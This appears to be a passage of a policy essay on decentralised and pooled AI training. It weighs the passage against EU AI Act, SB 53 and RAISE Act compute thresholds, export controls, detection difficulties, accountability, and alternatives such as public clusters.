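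Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can produce language or turn text into pictures or video. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold, which can be before training starts. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

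California's SB 53 applies to models starting at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and so does New York's RAISE Act, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Main duties | Covenant-72B's compute as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Copyright policy, summary of training data, technical documentation | 480% |
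| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | 5% |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports; large companies also need a published safety framework | 0.5% |

Covenant-72B and the unfinished Consilience are above the EU's lower threshold, while INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B and Stable Diffusion are below it. If the training compute of the largest pooled runs grows fivefold a year from Covenant-72B's level, it will pass 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028 and 10²⁶ in mid-2029. At the earlier rate of 20-fold a year, it would pass both by the end of 2027. Either way, the leading companies would have passed both levels years earlier.

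When a consortium releases a model, the European Commission usually treats its coordinator as the provider, the party responsible for meeting the duties in the EU's AI Act. For Covenant-72B, this would presumably be Covenant AI. A group that refines somebody else's model, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-2, normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Providers of free, open-source models do not have to produce the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

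New York's definition of a "person" includes any "group of persons acting in concert", so a pool without a company behind it could count as a developer. Officials would still have to find its members before they could enforce anything.

Both state laws are much lighter for developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less, which includes every pooled project so far. If such a project passed 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have to publish a short transparency report, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not need a safety framework, and under both laws, only developers above the revenue limit can be fined for failing to publish or report. California's SB 53 says that models from smaller companies may later pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that new legislation may then be necessary. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each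 year whether to update the law's definitions.

American export rules, by contrast, apply to chips and access to them, whatever the size of the training run. Since January 2026, companies applying for certain export licences have had to list remote users with links to China and seven other places, according to BIS, the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department. The November 2026 rule, which restricts Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, also requires licences for advanced chips sent to five more countries, including Indonesia and Malaysia, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These rules depend on data-centre owners knowing their customers, which is easier with a few large tenants than with many small ones. But a pool needs chips like any other developer, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain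 relevant.

### Thresholds miss some strong models already

The main weakness of these thresholds today is that developers can train highly capable models with too little compute to reach them, even without pooling. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, both trained on ordinary clusters, nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index but fell below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk if it judges that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

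Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that a fixed training-compute threshold covers more and more small developers as compute gets cheaper, but raising it to spare them exempts models as capable as those that originally worried legislators. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training total. For reasons like these, *Beyond Training* (2026) rejects the idea that training compute determines capability at the frontier. It reports a growing view among researchers that thresholds are useful as a first screen but not enough on their own.

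### Two kinds of distant training, two sets of problems

Kryś and colleagues' distinction between multi-site and community training matters for regulation because the two have nearly opposite effects. Multi-site training strengthens the leading companies, which governments already know, while community training could give strong models to people no government is watching.

They expect this spread of capabilities to matter most if companies that now publish their models' parameters stop doing so. People who want an unrestricted model can currently download one, and pooled training would give them another source.

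They also worry that models would be hard to shut down. An open-weight model is difficult to withdraw, but running it for many users still takes expensive hardware, usually in data centres, where authorities can intervene. If a network of equals both trained and ran a model, which no project has yet achieved, authorities would have no operator to give orders to.

The third problem is that if several cloud companies each supply part of a training run, none of them may realise how large the whole run is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares dividing a run this way to splitting up payments to avoid money-laundering checks. It warns that if distributed training keeps growing, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

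Kryś and colleagues recommend that cloud companies verify their customers and monitor workloads, and that researchers develop chips that help with these checks. They think this work is moving too slowly. The paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* adds whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and compute of unregistered clusters. Measuring memory makes sense because every site in a run like Covenant-72B's must hold a full copy of the model.

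Lower limits mean more inspections, and *The Closing Window* (2026) accepts that monitoring smaller clusters would be harder and more intrusive. If all the world's AI chips were in servers like the smallest allowed in Covenant-72B's run, inspectors would have to track nearly 900,000 servers, many of them at universities and small firms that have nothing to do with pooled training.

Some of these proposals are meant for a much stricter system than any in force, in which governments agree to restrain dangerous AI and check on one another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a country that splits a training run among 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. If this raised the cost by 30%, a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford it. That is a serious problem for a treaty, but volunteers with a server each are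 a much smaller worry than states with large data centres.

### Is the problem urgent?

Transformer reported that the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz thought the fears were overstated. Only about a dozen companies owned enough compute for a frontier model, even counting all their sites, so governments had few companies to watch. Cloud companies already collected data on their customers' use, and nobody could easily hide the construction of many data centres and the fibre between them. The article's one caution was that reinforcement learning might allow large training runs without such visible construction.

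The results of 2026 mostly support Heim and Pilz. The largest pooled run used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of venture capital in start-ups working on decentralised training, and reported an ambition to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. No pooled run has done so. Reinforcement learning has not yet changed this, since INTELLECT-2 barely improved on the model it started from and Prime Intellect trained its successor in a cluster.

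However, Kimi K2.5 took only about 12 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. If the compute used in pooled runs grows fivefold a year, a run could reach that amount in the second half of 2027, although its organisers would also need Moonshot's methods and data to get a comparable model. The fact that few companies have frontier-scale compute is less reassuring if a model trained with a hundredth of that compute can be dangerous.

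Kryś and colleagues want governments to judge pooled training by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists. At present it adds very little, because anyone can already download the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The researchers think intervention may be unnecessary if pools stay well behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve. That seems right for now, but the case for acting would become much stronger if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models while pools kept growing.

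### Wider access and someone to answer for the model

People who fear concentrated power have good reasons to welcome pooling. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and some of them rent it to competitors. If AI takes over more of the world's work, whoever controls the best models can decide who uses them and on what terms. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could help individuals and countries keep their economic and political influence. Pools might also be able to train on private data, such as recordings from cars, that the owners won't give to an AI company but could use on their own machines.

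So far, though, pools have taken no power from the leading companies. Pooled training has produced a model about as good as those of 2023, so anyone who needs the best models of 2026 still depends on those companies. One person can also dominate a pool, as the dispute over Bittensor suggested. Open-weight models trained on ordinary clusters currently do far more to widen access than pooled models do.

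People who worry about misuse want someone to be responsible for testing every strong model before release, correcting its faults and reporting serious incidents. After a disaster, investigators would struggle to question 70 contributors known only by their blockchain IDs. Financial supervision may not fill the gap. Wu (2026) points out in *Where AI meets blockchain* that regulators wrote the rules for cryptocurrency without expecting people to buy and sell AI computing power with tokens.

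Supporters of pooling can reply that a company cannot recall an open-weight model either, and that having a company answerable for a model does not guarantee responsible conduct. *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* goes further and argues that decentralised training would reduce the risk from frontier models. It considers models divided among many independently owned machines. Such a model has one safety advantage over a file that anyone can download, because it stops working if everyone who holds a particular part withdraws. In an emergency, however, strangers would have to agree quickly to withdraw, and some of them might be earning money from the model.

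At present, access and accountability conflict less than the arguments suggest. Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis each organised their own training runs, and all are easy to identify. Making the organiser responsible, as the EU usually does, would exclude hardly any participants. A hard choice between the two aims would arise only if a network with no organiser could train a strong model.

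### Pools, public clusters and competition policy

Governments that want more groups to train strong models can also build public clusters, or use competition law to stop cloud companies from favouring the developers they have invested in.

| | Who gains | Scale so far | Who answers for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Groups that own a few servers each | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP (Covenant-72B) | The organiser, if there is one |
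| Public clusters | Researchers with an approved project | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Apertus) | The institution that releases it |
| Competition policy | Developers that can pay market prices | No access ordered in the American and British inquiries | The developer |

Public clusters compare well with pooled training. The Swiss machine that trained Apertus supplied 13 times as much compute as the largest pool, and three named institutions are responsible for the model. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work on a larger model, with about a trillion parameters, on shared European public machines.

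A public owner is not automatically accountable, however. New York's RAISE Act exempts academic research at the state's universities and the Empire AI consortium, which runs a public cluster. Public programmes can also be slow to start. California's SB 53 provides only for a 14-member group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, and only if the state funds the planning.

Competition policy could affect far more compute, because it concerns the largest clusters. It would mainly help start-ups that have money but cannot get capacity or fair terms. A university group that cannot afford to rent a cluster would gain little unless prices fell substantially.

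A group like Ommer's would probably do best on a public cluster, if it could get time there. Pooling is a good second choice for universities that already own servers and would otherwise wait a year. According to Hyperdimensional, most universities have at best a few hundred GPUs, shared among the whole faculty. Combining several universities' GPUs would therefore give researchers much more to work with.

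RAND suggests combining the two approaches by linking data centres in several European countries. It recommends surveys of spare electricity and fibre, a list of pre-approved sites, and common permit rules. Such a project could build on EuroHPC, through which European countries already share supercomputers, so that an existing institution could be held accountable for the results. RAND counts about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation in Europe at the start of 2026, one-eleventh of its figure for the United States. If they all ran together for 100 days at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than Grok 4's training took. But all other users, public and private, would have to stop using those chips for more than three months.
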